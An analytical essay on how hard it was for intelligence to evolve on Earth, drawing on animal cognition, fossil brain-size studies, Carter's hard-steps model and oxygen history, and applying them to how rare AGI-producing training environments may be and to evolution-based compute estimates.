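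Crows, octopuses and humans all descend from an animal that already had neurons. Shulman and Bostrom take nervous systems to have arisen only once, and note that they may therefore have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. The ancestor could also have had some obscure gene or cell feature that had no visible effect at the time but made large brains possible much later. Perhaps several kinds of early nervous system were possible, most of them dead ends, and ours happened to be one that could be extended.

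This amounts to a fourth hypothesis, that the only hard part was evolving the right kind of nervous system. It predicts clever crows and octopuses just as strongly as "easy throughout" does. If we start with equal credence in all four hypotheses, discovering these animals lowers our credence that intelligence was hard to evolve only from three quarters to two thirds. Comparing living animals can't lower it much further, because every clever animal we know of inherited the same kind of neurons.

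The planet may also have been lucky, such as in its geology, its place in the Solar System or the asteroids that missed it. Shulman and Bostrom think this kind of luck matters less for their question, because an engineer building an intelligent machine does not have to solve the problem of meteor impacts. They find it somewhat more plausible that neurons involve a hidden design difficulty. Computer models of single neurons predict much of what neurons do but may leave out something subtle that matters.

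### Did large brains have to wait for the dinosaurs to die?

One claim about planetary luck that can be checked against fossils is that relative brain size stagnated while dinosaurs dominated the land, and rose only after a mass extinction removed them 66 million years ago. On this account, the extinction had to be severe enough to end their dominance but mild enough to spare the ancestors of crows, elephants and people. If so, the other clever animals owe their existence to the same luck as we do, and they are poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

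For mammals, the fossils support only part of this. Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022), in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, measured the brain cavities of fossil skulls, including 34 new scans of mammals from the 32 million years after the extinction. Mammals had already evolved larger brains for their size in several bursts while dinosaurs were alive. After the extinction, their relative brain size fell because their bodies grew faster than their brains. It began to rise again only about 56 million years ago, separately in primates, rodents, carnivores and the group that includes whales. Bertrand and colleagues attribute this rise to growing competition as habitats filled up.

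Jerison, Early and colleagues (2025), in *Digitized endocasts and brains*, found that the neocortex expanded too, from about 20% of the surface of the mammalian forebrain some 60 million years ago to an average of 50% today. Their fossils do not go back far enough to compare this with the age of dinosaurs, and they used traditional methods that do not account for how the species are related.

Birds fit the claim better. Ksepka, Balanoff and colleagues (2020), in *Tempo and Pattern of Avian Brain Size Evolution*, compared more than 2,000 species of living birds, fossil birds and dinosaurs. Relative to body size, early birds had brains about as large as those of closely related dinosaurs. The major changes came soon after the extinction, when several groups of birds evolved smaller bodies but their brains did not shrink in proportion.

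The bird brain had begun to reorganise earlier, though. *Cretaceous bird from Brazil informs the evolution of the avian skull* (Chiappe, Navalón and colleagues, 2024) describes *Navaornis*, which lived between 85 and 75 million years ago. Its brain had the bent shape typical of living birds, and its forebrain was wider than that of *Archaeopteryx*, the earliest known bird, but still small by modern standards.

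The extinction therefore probably gave birds and mammals an opportunity they would not otherwise have had. But several lineages then evolved large brains separately, with the mammals among them starting about ten million years after the extinction. Crow-level cognition could still be fairly easy to reach once the opportunity exists, even if birds and mammals were both lucky to get that opportunity.

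The extinction mattered much less for octopuses. *Giant genome of the vampire squid reveals the derived state* dates the split between their lineage and that of squid and cuttlefish to between about 260 and 235 million years ago. *Molecular clocks indicate turnover and diversification of modern coleoid cephalopods* places the diversification of most modern octopuses in the Jurassic, when dinosaurs were flourishing. If octopuses and cuttlefish inherited the beginnings of their intelligence from a common ancestor, those beginnings predate the extinction by more than 160 million years.

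There is little direct evidence of how clever early octopuses were. Ikegami and colleagues describe giant octopuses from the late Cretaceous, shortly before the mass extinction, whose jaws are more worn on one side than the other. They take this as a sign that the animals favoured one side, and hence that they had complex brains. Scientific American called such asymmetry a sign of advanced cognition, but Mutterlose, one of the researchers, told NPR (2026) only that it "might indicate" a fairly well developed brain. Mutterlose's more cautious reading is better, since an animal can favour one side without being able to solve new problems.

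### Are the clever lineages separate samples?

Two clever lineages may share an advantage from a more recent ancestor, even if there was no luck in a distant ancestor or on the planet as a whole. Parrots and crows, for example, both inherited an unusually neuron-rich brain from an early land bird.

Suppose the obstacle is moderately difficult, so that any given lineage has a one in ten chance of reaching crow level. If parrots and crows got there separately, the chance that both would succeed was one in 100. If their common ancestor overcame the obstacle for both of them, it was one in ten. When the other two hypotheses make clever parrots and crows certain, credence in "hard before crow level" falls from a third to 0.5% if the two succeeded separately, but only to about 5% if their ancestor overcame the obstacle. Adding more clever birds to the list would change these figures very little.

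Birds and mammals may also have benefited from the same kind of change. Kverková and colleagues suggest that warm-bloodedness made additional neurons easier to sustain. A warm-blooded animal already uses so much energy that a larger brain increases its total needs by a smaller percentage. The naked mole-rat fits this explanation, since it is a mammal that barely controls its body temperature and its forebrain has about as few neurons for its size as a reptile's. Cephalopods became intelligent without being warm-blooded, so they are stronger evidence than another bird or mammal would be.

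### Could a crow's intelligence be extended?

Crows and octopuses may also think in ways that could not easily develop into general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat every human at chess but use methods that engineers cannot easily adapt to other tasks. If crow cognition is like that, we can infer little from its evolution about how hard it was to evolve the kind of cognition that our ancestors built on.

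Measurements of crow brains are somewhat reassuring. Kverková and colleagues found that the number of neurons rises with brain mass along the same curve in monkeys, apes and the group of land birds that includes crows. If crows evolved larger brains, they would presumably gain neurons about as fast as primates. Ksepka and colleagues found that brain size relative to body size has evolved faster in the crow family than in any other group of birds, and that crows, like human ancestors, evolved larger bodies and larger brains together. Parrots' brains became large for their bodies mainly because parrots evolved smaller bodies.

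These measurements don't suggest that crow brains had reached any limit other than the weight a flying animal can carry. But they only concern the number of neurons, and a brain can gain neurons without becoming able to learn a language. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that crow cognition is an easily evolved dead end should therefore give the evidence from crows less weight. In the example with three hypotheses, the chance of seeing clever crows if the useful kind of cognition is hard to evolve then rises from almost nothing to about half the chance under the other two hypotheses. Credence in hard evolution then falls from 67% to 60%, instead of to 50%.

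### Would we see any rivals?

Human-level intelligence evolved only once, which seems to suggest that the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence is hard. If it were easy, we might expect elephants or parrots to have taken it too. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first species to take it may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction, including, in their view, all other human species, and are now firmly established as the dominant tool-users. If parrots had built a civilisation first, they might have done the same to our ancestors, and would now know of no other species with their level of intelligence.

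Two species could reach this level independently and meet only if they did so at almost the same time. If five other clever lineages each needed another 50 million years on average, one of them would succeed about every 10 million years. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, so the chance that one of the five would have succeeded in that time is only about 3%, even though the last stage would be easy by the standards of evolution.

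How strongly our being alone suggests a hard last stage therefore depends on how reliably the first civilisation prevents others. Suppose it has an 80% chance of preventing them, and that if it failed, an easy last stage would certainly have produced a rival by now. The probability of finding ourselves alone is then 0.8 if the last stage is easy and 1 if it is hard. Someone who thought the two equally likely should raise their credence in a hard last stage from 50% to about 56%.

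Dolphins are a partial exception because they have no limbs that can make or use complex tools. Dolphins as intelligent as people could have lived in the sea for millions of years without building anything that would have stopped our ancestors from evolving. The selection effect does not explain why such dolphins never appeared, so their absence is some evidence that human-level intelligence does not readily evolve from the cognition of clever animals. This evidence is weak because an animal without hands may also gain less from becoming more intelligent.

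## What does the timing of evolution on Earth add?

Crow intelligence is evidence only about the middle part of the evolution of human intelligence, from the first nervous systems to flexible problem-solving. The dates of events in our own ancestry cover the whole process, and they provide some evidence even though we had to exist to observe them.

### Carter's argument

The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out in 1983 that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is close to the total time the planet will be habitable. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably evaporate its oceans in a little over a billion years. The pace of evolution depends on biology and the Sun's lifespan depends on nuclear physics, so there is no obvious reason the two should be similar. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) illustrates how rarely unrelated timescales match by comparing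 the length of Earth's year, which depends on gravity, with radioactive half-lives, which depend on forces inside the atomic nucleus. Only 38 of about 3,000 known half-lives are within a factor of ten of one year.

Carter asked how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, on a planet that stayed habitable indefinitely. If the average were much shorter than Earth's habitable period, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it were about the same, that would be a coincidence. If it were far longer, most planets would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would have to do so before they became uninhabitable. Their inhabitants would find, roughly as we do, that intelligence took much of the habitable period to evolve. Carter therefore concluded that civilisations like ours are probably rare.

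This reasoning assumes the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with civilisations as the reference class. It also assumes that only bad luck would have delayed intelligence on Earth, which some geobiologists now dispute.

### Hard steps

A hard step is an evolutionary step expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson that shows how such steps behave. Someone has to open five locks, one after another, by trying combinations at random. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The person has one hour, and we hear only about successes. In a typical success, the times might be 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easiest locks took about as long as usual, but nobody could tell from the other three times which lock was hardest.

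A lock that takes ten hours to open on average is almost equally likely to open in any minute of the first hour, and so is a lock that takes a million years on average. The million-year lock will almost never open within that hour, but when it does, it takes about as long on average as a ten-hour lock that opens within the hour.

The arithmetic is simple if each step has a constant chance of happening per year once the previous one is complete. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is then proportional to t^n. Among planets that complete them all within a habitable period T, the dates of the steps are spread like n random points on a line of length T. The gaps between them average T/(n + 1), and so does the time left over at the end. For at least L to be left over, every point must miss the last stretch of the line, which has a probability of

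(1 − L/T)^n

The table uses a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain.

| Hard steps | Average gap (billion years) | Chance of at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.42 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.05 | About one in five billion |

A handful of hard steps fits Earth's history well, but hundreds do not. This matters because intelligence could be hard to evolve if brains need a very long series of lucky improvements. Under this model, we would then have evolved at the very end of the habitable period.

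The number of steps is adjustable, though, which makes the model easy to fit. Carter originally assumed that Earth would stay habitable for about 10 billion years, and proposed only one or two hard steps, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain. After climate models reduced the estimate of the remaining time to about a billion years, Carter raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). A newer estimate gives Earth another 1.8 billion years. If that estimate is right, two or three steps fit best, and the chance of having that much time left after seven steps falls from 21% to 9%.

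### How many hard steps could there be in the evolution of brains?

Suppose there were seven hard steps, and that the last came only recently, after about 4 billion years. The other six should be scattered at random over those 4 billion years. The chance that any of them falls within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is

1 − (1 − 6/4,000)^6 ≈ 0.9%

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has probably occurred since the split. The timing cannot rule out that one step, because if the final hard step is what makes civilisation possible, civilisation will follow soon after it, however long the step took to arrive.

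The same calculation can be applied to the roughly 560 million years since the wormlike ancestor we share with octopuses. There is about a 60% chance that at least one of the six earlier steps falls in that period, but only a 4% chance that three or more do. Even if the evolution of brains after the first nervous systems required extraordinary luck, it probably did so only a few times.

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online essay, describes how a single lucky step could have produced human intelligence. In this scenario, a chimpanzee-like ancestor had a crude mechanism for solving problems in a few narrow domains. By extreme luck, a far more powerful mechanism replaced it. Ordinary selection then quickly adapted the rest of the brain to use it. The fossil record would show a rapid but unremarkable growth in brain size, and engineers trying to reproduce the lucky part might search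 for a very long time.

The essay acknowledges a weak point in the scenario. A hard step usually comes long after it first becomes possible, so whatever it required should have existed long before it. The essay suggests hands as a possible requirement, dating them to about 100 million years ago. With six earlier hard steps, the chance of a wait that short is about 14%, which is not a serious problem for the scenario. But if the step also required something that evolved only 12 million years ago, when the great apes had begun to diverge, the chance is about 2%. A lucky late step is therefore most plausible if many earlier mammals could also have taken it.

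Some kinds of luck would not show up in the dates. Shulman and Bostrom note that if most early nervous systems are dead ends, but one kind or another evolves quickly and shuts out its rivals, most planets lose their chance of intelligence at once and the lucky ones show no delay. Catastrophes could also change the timing. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) models disasters that undo earlier steps. When these harm complex life more than simple life, the hard steps cluster towards the present, so the past 500 million years could contain more hard steps than the calculation above suggests.

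### Estimating the rates

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) turned Carter's argument into a statistical model. They fixed the number of steps in advance and used the dates of those steps to estimate how long each usually takes. Their main version has four steps: the origin of life, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They assumed that each step has a constant chance per year once the previous one is complete, and corrected for the fact that we could only have observed a success. They assumed no prior knowledge of even the order of magnitude of each expected time, allowing anything from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10^19 years.

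Without the dates, these assumptions gave an 18% probability to rates that imply a more than 1% chance that all four steps would happen within Earth's habitable period. With the dates included, that probability fell to 0.03%. With only two steps, the origin of life and the emergence of intelligence, it fell from 42% to 2.6%.

The dates count heavily against fast rates, because a step that took a billion years is unlikely to take ten million on average. But they cannot distinguish an expected time of a trillion years from one a million times longer, so the extreme rarity comes largely from the initial assumption that such long times are possible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that, with three steps, the expected time per step would have to be capped at about 40 billion years to put even 10% of the probability on rates that give intelligence more than a 10% chance. They consider that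 cap unreasonably strict, but a biologist who thinks that evolution reliably finds such innovations might not. Adopting SIA also reverses their result.

The astronomer David Kipping tried to avoid the dispute about starting assumptions by comparing only extreme cases. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) models two steps, life and then intelligence, within a habitable period of 5.3 billion years. The oldest undisputed microfossils favour a quick start to life over a slow one by about 3 to 1, and chemical traces, which are more disputed, raise this to about 9 to 1. For intelligence, Kipping compared the hypothesis that it usually takes much longer to evolve than it did on Earth with the average over all possible rates. The odds were only 3 to 2 in favour of intelligence being rare.

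Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, updated the first result after geneticists dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, about 200 million years after the oceans formed. The minimum odds for a quick start are

T/(2t) = 5.304/(2 × 0.204) ≈ 13

where t is the time that life took to appear. Kipping cautions that the new date may not hold up, and that planets like the early Earth may themselves be rare.

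The 13-to-1 odds for easy life come from a hard-steps calculation. If life and intelligence were both hard, the chance of life starting within the first 200 million years would be only about one in 13. This treats everything after the origin of life as a single step. If four hard steps followed instead of one, life would have had to start early to leave time for them, and the chance of such an early start would rise to about 18%. The odds for easy life would then fall to less than 6 to 1. Either way, life starting quickly is no evidence that intelligence follows.

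### Did evolution have to wait for oxygen?

Carter found it hard to think of any reason why intelligence should have been delayed if it was easy to evolve. In a 2025 *Science Advances* paper, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Daniel Mills and colleagues reply with several geological reasons, the best documented of which involves oxygen.

For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the air contained almost no oxygen. Oxygen rose above trace amounts between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, after bacteria had evolved the kind of photosynthesis that releases it, and settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and an open fire needs about 88%. On these figures, humans could not have lived on Earth or built an industry based on combustion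 during the first 91% of its history. If so, the late rise in oxygen is enough to explain why humans appeared late, without appealing to luck.

Mills and colleagues also question whether five commonly proposed hard steps were improbable: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals and humans. Each seems to have arisen only once, which most biologists take as a sign of improbability, but other origins may have left no trace. Algae and plants descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought that this had happened only once, but the ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella*, did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out in the distant past, biologists would never have learned of them.

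An innovation may also prevent itself from evolving again. The first organisms to use it can occupy all the available habitats, or change the planet so that it cannot arise a second time. Photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which life began. The suggestion that humans keep other species from reaching our level is another example.

A lack of oxygen explains some delays better than others. Animals may need as little as 0.1% to 1% of the present level, and by some estimates the air contained that much hundreds of millions of years before animals appeared. The rise of oxygen may itself have depended on chance. Mills and colleagues argue that oxygen was bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis had evolved, but concede that nobody knows how typical Earth's starting conditions were.

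Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of this objection. They assumed that two of the transitions were impossible until late in Earth's history, one until oxygen had risen and the last until vertebrates lived on land. Fast rates became more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability stayed on rates that gave intelligence less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. Again, much of that probability comes from their starting assumptions, which allowed very long transition times.

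If intelligence could not begin to evolve until oxygen rose 400 million years ago, and the window for it has 1.1 billion years left, our ancestors needed only the first 27% of that window. A process with one hard step would finish that early 27% of the time, one with two hard steps about 7%, and one with three about 2%. A late rise in oxygen therefore weakens Carter's case that any hard steps were necessary, and strengthens the case against many of them in the recent evolution of animals.

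### Hanson's reply

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that each of the great transitions might have waited for the right conditions. He distinguishes four kinds of step. Some need a change in the surroundings, some take a roughly fixed time, some depend on repeated attempts at something improbable, and some give a planet only one chance, with a permanent result. Mills and colleagues rely on the first two kinds. Hanson objects that their account leaves two facts unexplained.

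The transitions are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, with gaps about as long as the time Earth will remain habitable. Hard steps would produce this pattern, but without them it looks like a coincidence. Mills and colleagues themselves calculate that their five candidates are 0.84 billion years apart on average, and that the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest.

But the gaps are more even than hard steps would usually produce. If random points divide a period into four gaps, the average length of the longest is about eight times that of the shortest. The evenness may partly reflect how people choose important events, since two innovations close together are easy to count as one. The gaps still roughly agree with the time left, which is modest evidence for hard steps.

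Hanson's other fact is that we see no alien civilisations. If Earth-like planets regularly produced civilisations, some should have spread far enough for us to see them, yet Hanson estimates that such visible civilisations arise only about once per million galaxies. If there were no improbable steps in our past, there must be an enormous obstacle still ahead of us, or an early one that gave each planet a single chance. Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for alien signals do not find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little. That is a reasonable explanation for the lack of radio signals, but a weaker one for the lack of civilisations that remake whole galaxies. Even if Hanson is right, we cannot tell from this absence where the obstacle lies. It could be the origin of life, in which case brains might still evolve easily wherever there are animals.

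### What could settle the dispute?

Telescopes may soon be able to test some of these claims by measuring the gases around distant planets. If the origin of life is a hard step, few Earth-like planets should have gases that only life produces. If photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen is the obstacle, many should have life but few much oxygen. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich air to be common on planets that are old enough.

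Small, dim stars called red dwarfs offer another test because they can last a trillion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if planets around red dwarfs were as habitable as Earth, hard steps would be between ten thousand and ten billion times as likely to be completed there. We would then expect to orbit a red dwarf. Because we orbit the Sun instead, their model predicts that planets around red dwarfs are hostile to complex life, and evidence that they are hospitable would count against it.

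Finding a microbe on Earth unrelated to all other life would show that life can start more than once, and fossils of complex cells from a separate lineage would show that cells with a nucleus can too. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that a second origin is far more informative than an earlier date for the first. Even if nucleated cells were found to be 3 billion years old, instead of less than 2 billion, the expected time for them to evolve could still be more than a trillion years.

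Most of these observations concern microbes and oxygen. To learn whether the step from clever animals to civilisation is hard, astronomers would have to find signs of technology on other planets, or search old, oxygen-rich planets thoroughly enough to be confident that there are none.

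## What does the animal record imply about how rare AGI-producing training environments are?

An engineer trying to build AGI needs to know what share of training environments would produce it through ordinary training. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo named two opposed views about that share. Under the easy paths hypothesis, ordinary training would lead to general intelligence in many environments. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, even among complex ones that combine many separate tasks, and most models will get stuck with narrow skills.

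### Scoring best and getting there

Ngo separated two questions about any environment. Would a generally intelligent model score much better in it than a narrow one? And would small improvements lead from an untrained model to a general one? Training improves a model's score a little at a time, so if the first steps towards general intelligence lower the score, training will probably not take them, however well a generally intelligent model would do.

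Suppose memorised tricks solve 90% of a set of puzzles, half-developed reasoning solves 70%, and fully developed reasoning solves 99%. A model that has learned the tricks would have to get worse before it could reach 99%, so training leaves it at 90%. If the designer adds enough unfamiliar puzzles that the tricks solve only 60%, half-developed reasoning becomes an improvement, and training can build on it. Evolution faced a similar problem in getting language started.

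The training method matters too. A perfect method would find the best-scoring model regardless of the intermediate models, so only the first question would matter. Ngo assumed that engineers would keep using methods that make small adjustments and would not build much knowledge into their models by hand.

Ngo took the hard paths hypothesis seriously because of the history of AI. Researchers once expected that a program would need general intelligence to excel at chess, Go or the strategy game StarCraft, but for each game engineers built a program that could do little else. Training can directly reward a model only for its performance on the tasks it is given, not on tasks it has never seen. Large neural networks can even memorise random answers. Regularisation techniques discourage this, but Ngo thought it unclear whether they could produce the breadth that lets people do mathematics, which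 their ancestors did not evolve to do.

Critics replied that a lack of suitable environments was not holding AI back in 2020, since researchers still had plenty of games their programs could not master. Ngo answered that different tasks might still bring much faster progress, and that the shortage would matter more in later decades. Ngo also accepted that GPT-3, a language model released that year, was some evidence that the environment mattered less than expected.

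### Giving animals a human number of neurons

Other animals might lack only a larger brain. To separate the effect of brain size from that of environment, Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which an animal species gets as many neurons as a human has, without its brain becoming bigger or heavier or needing more energy. Its body stays the same, and only its brain's wiring and contents evolve for a hundred million years, without human interference. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should become able to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws under these conditions.

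Ngo expected most would not. Almost any species would evolve some new skills, because free neurons are worth using even for small benefits, but those skills would serve the life the animal already leads. Many animals are too solitary to gain much from communicating, and language may not be very valuable even to social ones. Most animals have no body part that can use complex tools. Some might soon become so good at exploiting other animals that further intelligence would add little.

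An octopus with about 170 times as many neurons as it has now, and without the burden of supporting them, might become a superb hunter, but its life would still be short and solitary. The extra neurons would not give it more to learn. González-Forero and Gardner's model of human evolution supports this, since human-sized brains evolved in it only when additional skills remained nearly as useful as earlier ones.

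The experiment probably makes success look rarer than it would be in nature because it holds the body fixed, whereas a real lineage can evolve a better voice or more dexterous limbs along with its brain. Nobody can run the experiment, so Ngo's answer is a judgement about biology that others could reasonably dispute.

Ngo also warned that even if many species succeeded, AI training might not. Earth's animals share conditions that may have helped all of them, such as ancient competition for mates and the small capacity of DNA. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes, and the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, at 10^14 to 10^15. That is less than one byte for every 100,000 synapses, a limit that may push animals towards general ways of learning more strongly than anything in AI training does by default. The limit cannot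 be enough on its own, however, because a mouse's genome is about the same size as ours.

### Rare among what?

Shulman asks what Earth is a typical example of. The answer determines what "rare" means.

| Sample | One trial | What Earth's record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Planets | The whole history of life on a planet | One success, which we were bound to observe |
| Ways of life on Earth | One lineage in its habitat | Several cases of flexible intelligence, one of human-level intelligence |
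| Environments that people design | One course of training | Nothing directly |

Even on Earth, the success rate depends on which lineages we count. Humans belong to one of six clever lineages, but they are also one of the billions of species that have ever lived, so the rate could be one in six or one in billions. The selection effect guarantees the one success in either case.

Intelligence could also be common among planets and rare among habitats. Suppose each lineage has a one in a million chance of reaching human level, and a planet has ten million lineages. The chance that at least one succeeds is

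1 − (1 − 10^−6)^(10^7) ≈ 99.995%

Nearly every such planet would produce a civilisation, but an engineer who copied the habitat of a random lineage would almost certainly fail. Conversely, intelligence could be rare among planets because oxygen never rises on most of them, a problem engineers do not face.

Designed environments leave out most of nature's detail, but they can include things that no nonhuman animal's habitat contains, such as a library. Because they are not a random sample of habitats, the success rate in nature is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the success rate in training. The animal record is more useful as evidence about which features an environment should have.

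### Which pressures can a designer supply?

The pressures that seem to have favoured intelligence in animals differ greatly in how easily a designer can reproduce them. Variable tasks look easiest, since a program can generate millions of mazes, but solving them all may still require only skill at mazes. Different kinds of task are harder to supply. Variety in the kind of task seems to matter, since Billard and colleagues' cuttlefish coped with an unfamiliar item only after training on three kinds of prey. In AXRP's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo explains that a system can rely on memorised rules in a narrow domain, but needs something more when its tasks vary widely, take a long time or come with little data.

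Reliable feedback is easy to get when a program can check the result, as in games, calculations and much of software, but hard to get when people have to judge the work or wait years for the outcome. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI models can handle software tasks about 20 times longer when the results are easy to check than in the standard tests of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need. Designers can at least provide a clearer signal than nature does. An animal can behave cleverly and still die in a flood, so reproductive success is, as Cotra notes, a very noisy signal of ability.

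Other agents are also fairly easy to provide. A designer can reproduce the escalation between clever rivals by having a model compete with copies of itself, as the Go program AlphaGo did. The main requirement is computing power to run the copies. But competing at Go teaches a model only Go, and copies of one model tend to share the same weaknesses. A raven has to deal with rivals, mates and predators that differ from it and from one another.

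Long horizons are much more expensive. A nutcracker that stores seeds in autumn does not find out until winter whether it can recover them. Cotra calls the time a model has to act before it can tell how well it did the effective horizon length, and estimates the computation needed for training as

(operations per second of experience) × (seconds per horizon) × (number of horizons)

Suppose a model uses 10^16 operations per second of experience and needs 10^14 examples. Training takes 10^30 operations if each example lasts one second, and about 3 × 10^37 if each lasts a year. Cotra's central estimates ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38, depending mostly on how long each example lasts. A designer can reduce the computation by splitting a long task into short ones and giving feedback on each, provided that doing well on the short tasks leads to doing well on the long one.

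Only some forms of manipulation are easy to provide in a training environment. Ngo expected that simulating flexible handling of objects would be very hard, since even the best video games of 2020 fell far short. Robots can handle real objects, but only as fast as the physical world allows. Software is a partial substitute, because a model that writes programs can build, combine and test things without hands. It's unclear how far this exercises the abilities that apes and crows use to make tools.

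Inherited culture gives designers their greatest advantage. Only one lineage evolved cumulative culture, but anyone can train a model on its written products. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) estimates that by about age 30, a person has taken in roughly 10^15 bits through the senses but only about 10^10 bits of language. An animal with a similar brain and lifespan would get the sensory data but not the language. By these figures, language is about one part in 100,000 of what a person takes in, yet it carries knowledge that billions of people gathered.

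Text is also efficient to learn from, because a model that predicts the next word gets feedback on every word. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and a long attempt may yield only one success or failure, so this method is plausibly less efficient. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 essay, estimates that current reinforcement learning is between a thousand and a million times less efficient, but doesn't explain how they got that range.

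Ngo accepted that AI trained on language data does not have to invent language, but doubted that the data supplies everything else it needs. A model might learn to repeat existing science without learning to do science. Training it to invent theories might take thousands or millions of examples, and people have not produced that many good theories.

### Can designers do better than nature?

Shulman and Bostrom think the environment most like nature is unlikely to be the best one for evolving intelligence. They suggest an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning instead of fast reactions or sharp eyesight. Engineers can also ignore the energy limits that kept many animals' brains small.

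These advantages help only with features that designers know about. Ngo lists ten candidates from human history: large groups, energy-rich cooked food, coordinated hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, teaching, detecting rule-breakers, dexterous fingers, a versatile voice and sharp senses. If human intelligence required most of these at once, a good environment could be hard to design. Biologists may also have overlooked other features that mattered just as much. Ngo also cautions against being sure which tasks require general intelligence, since earlier researchers wrongly thought chess did.

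A designer does not have to try all 1,024 combinations of the ten features, because an environment with all ten includes whichever ones are necessary. This approach fails if some features interfere with others or if the list omits an important one. Octopuses evolved at least flexible intelligence without several of the ten, so some of them may not be necessary.

### How rarity affects the cost

Suppose a fraction p of environments would produce AGI, and a full course of training in any one of them costs C. A designer who picks environments at random will need 1/p attempts on average, so the search will cost about

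C/p

If one environment in a thousand produces AGI, finding one takes a thousand training runs on average, and there is a 37% chance that the first thousand will all fail.

Instead of searching blindly, real designers could first try each environment on a small model at a thousandth of the cost. If results from small models reliably predicted which environments work at full size, a thousand small trials would cost C and the final full-sized one another C, for a total of 2C instead of 1,000C. But some abilities may appear only in large models. Cotra suggested in 2020 that this might be why models were still bad at learning new skills quickly. Designers relying on small trials would then reject good environments along with bad ones.

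### Repeating evolution on computers

Repeating evolution, which is known to have worked, would avoid the need to choose an environment. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that doing so within a year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. They started with the world's 10^19 insects, gave each as many neurons as a fruit fly (about 10^5), and multiplied the total by ten to cover other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons. A computer would have to run these a billion times faster than life to fit a billion years into one. Simulating a neuron for one second takes about 1,000 operations with a simple model and about 10^10 with the most detailed one. Models that treat groups of neurons as units might need only about one operation per neuron. These figures reproduce the upper estimate of 10^44, but they give a lower estimate of about 10^34, a thousand times the published 10^31.

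Cotra's "evolution anchor" is a similar estimate, but of total operations instead of operations per second. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 operations per second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Over roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, this gives

10^4 × 10^21 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations

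The evolution estimate was one of six that Cotra combined, and it had a weight of 10%. Cotra gave another 10% to the possibility that AI would need even more computation, perhaps because training would keep getting stuck in dead ends. Cotra thought evolution had probably been wasteful, since population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, not on how many a search for intelligence requires. Training the StarCraft program AlphaStar took about 10^23 operations, which is fewer than evolution performed in one second on this estimate.

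*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects criticisms of the anchor and adds an estimate based on energy. The table compares several totals, including a rough one for human ancestors alone. The rough total assumes ten million individuals with modern brains over the 6 million years since our line split from the chimpanzee line, which is probably too generous.

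| What the estimate counts | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Brains of human ancestors since the split from chimpanzees | 2 × 10^36 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth, converted as efficiently as a human body or brain would | 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 |
| All nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| All nervous systems (Shulman and Bostrom, running for one year) | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth, converted at the theoretical limit of efficiency | 10^45 |
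| A simulation of the whole Earth at the level of molecules | 10^60 |

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* takes the nematodes as a sign that the method is unrealistic, because they account for over 90% of Cotra's total and their thinking had no bearing on how humans evolved. This criticism is fair if the hard part of evolving intelligence came late, in which case the first row is closer to the relevant amount of computation. But if evolution was a blind search, its unsuccessful lineages were part of the search, and leaving them out would understate the computation required.

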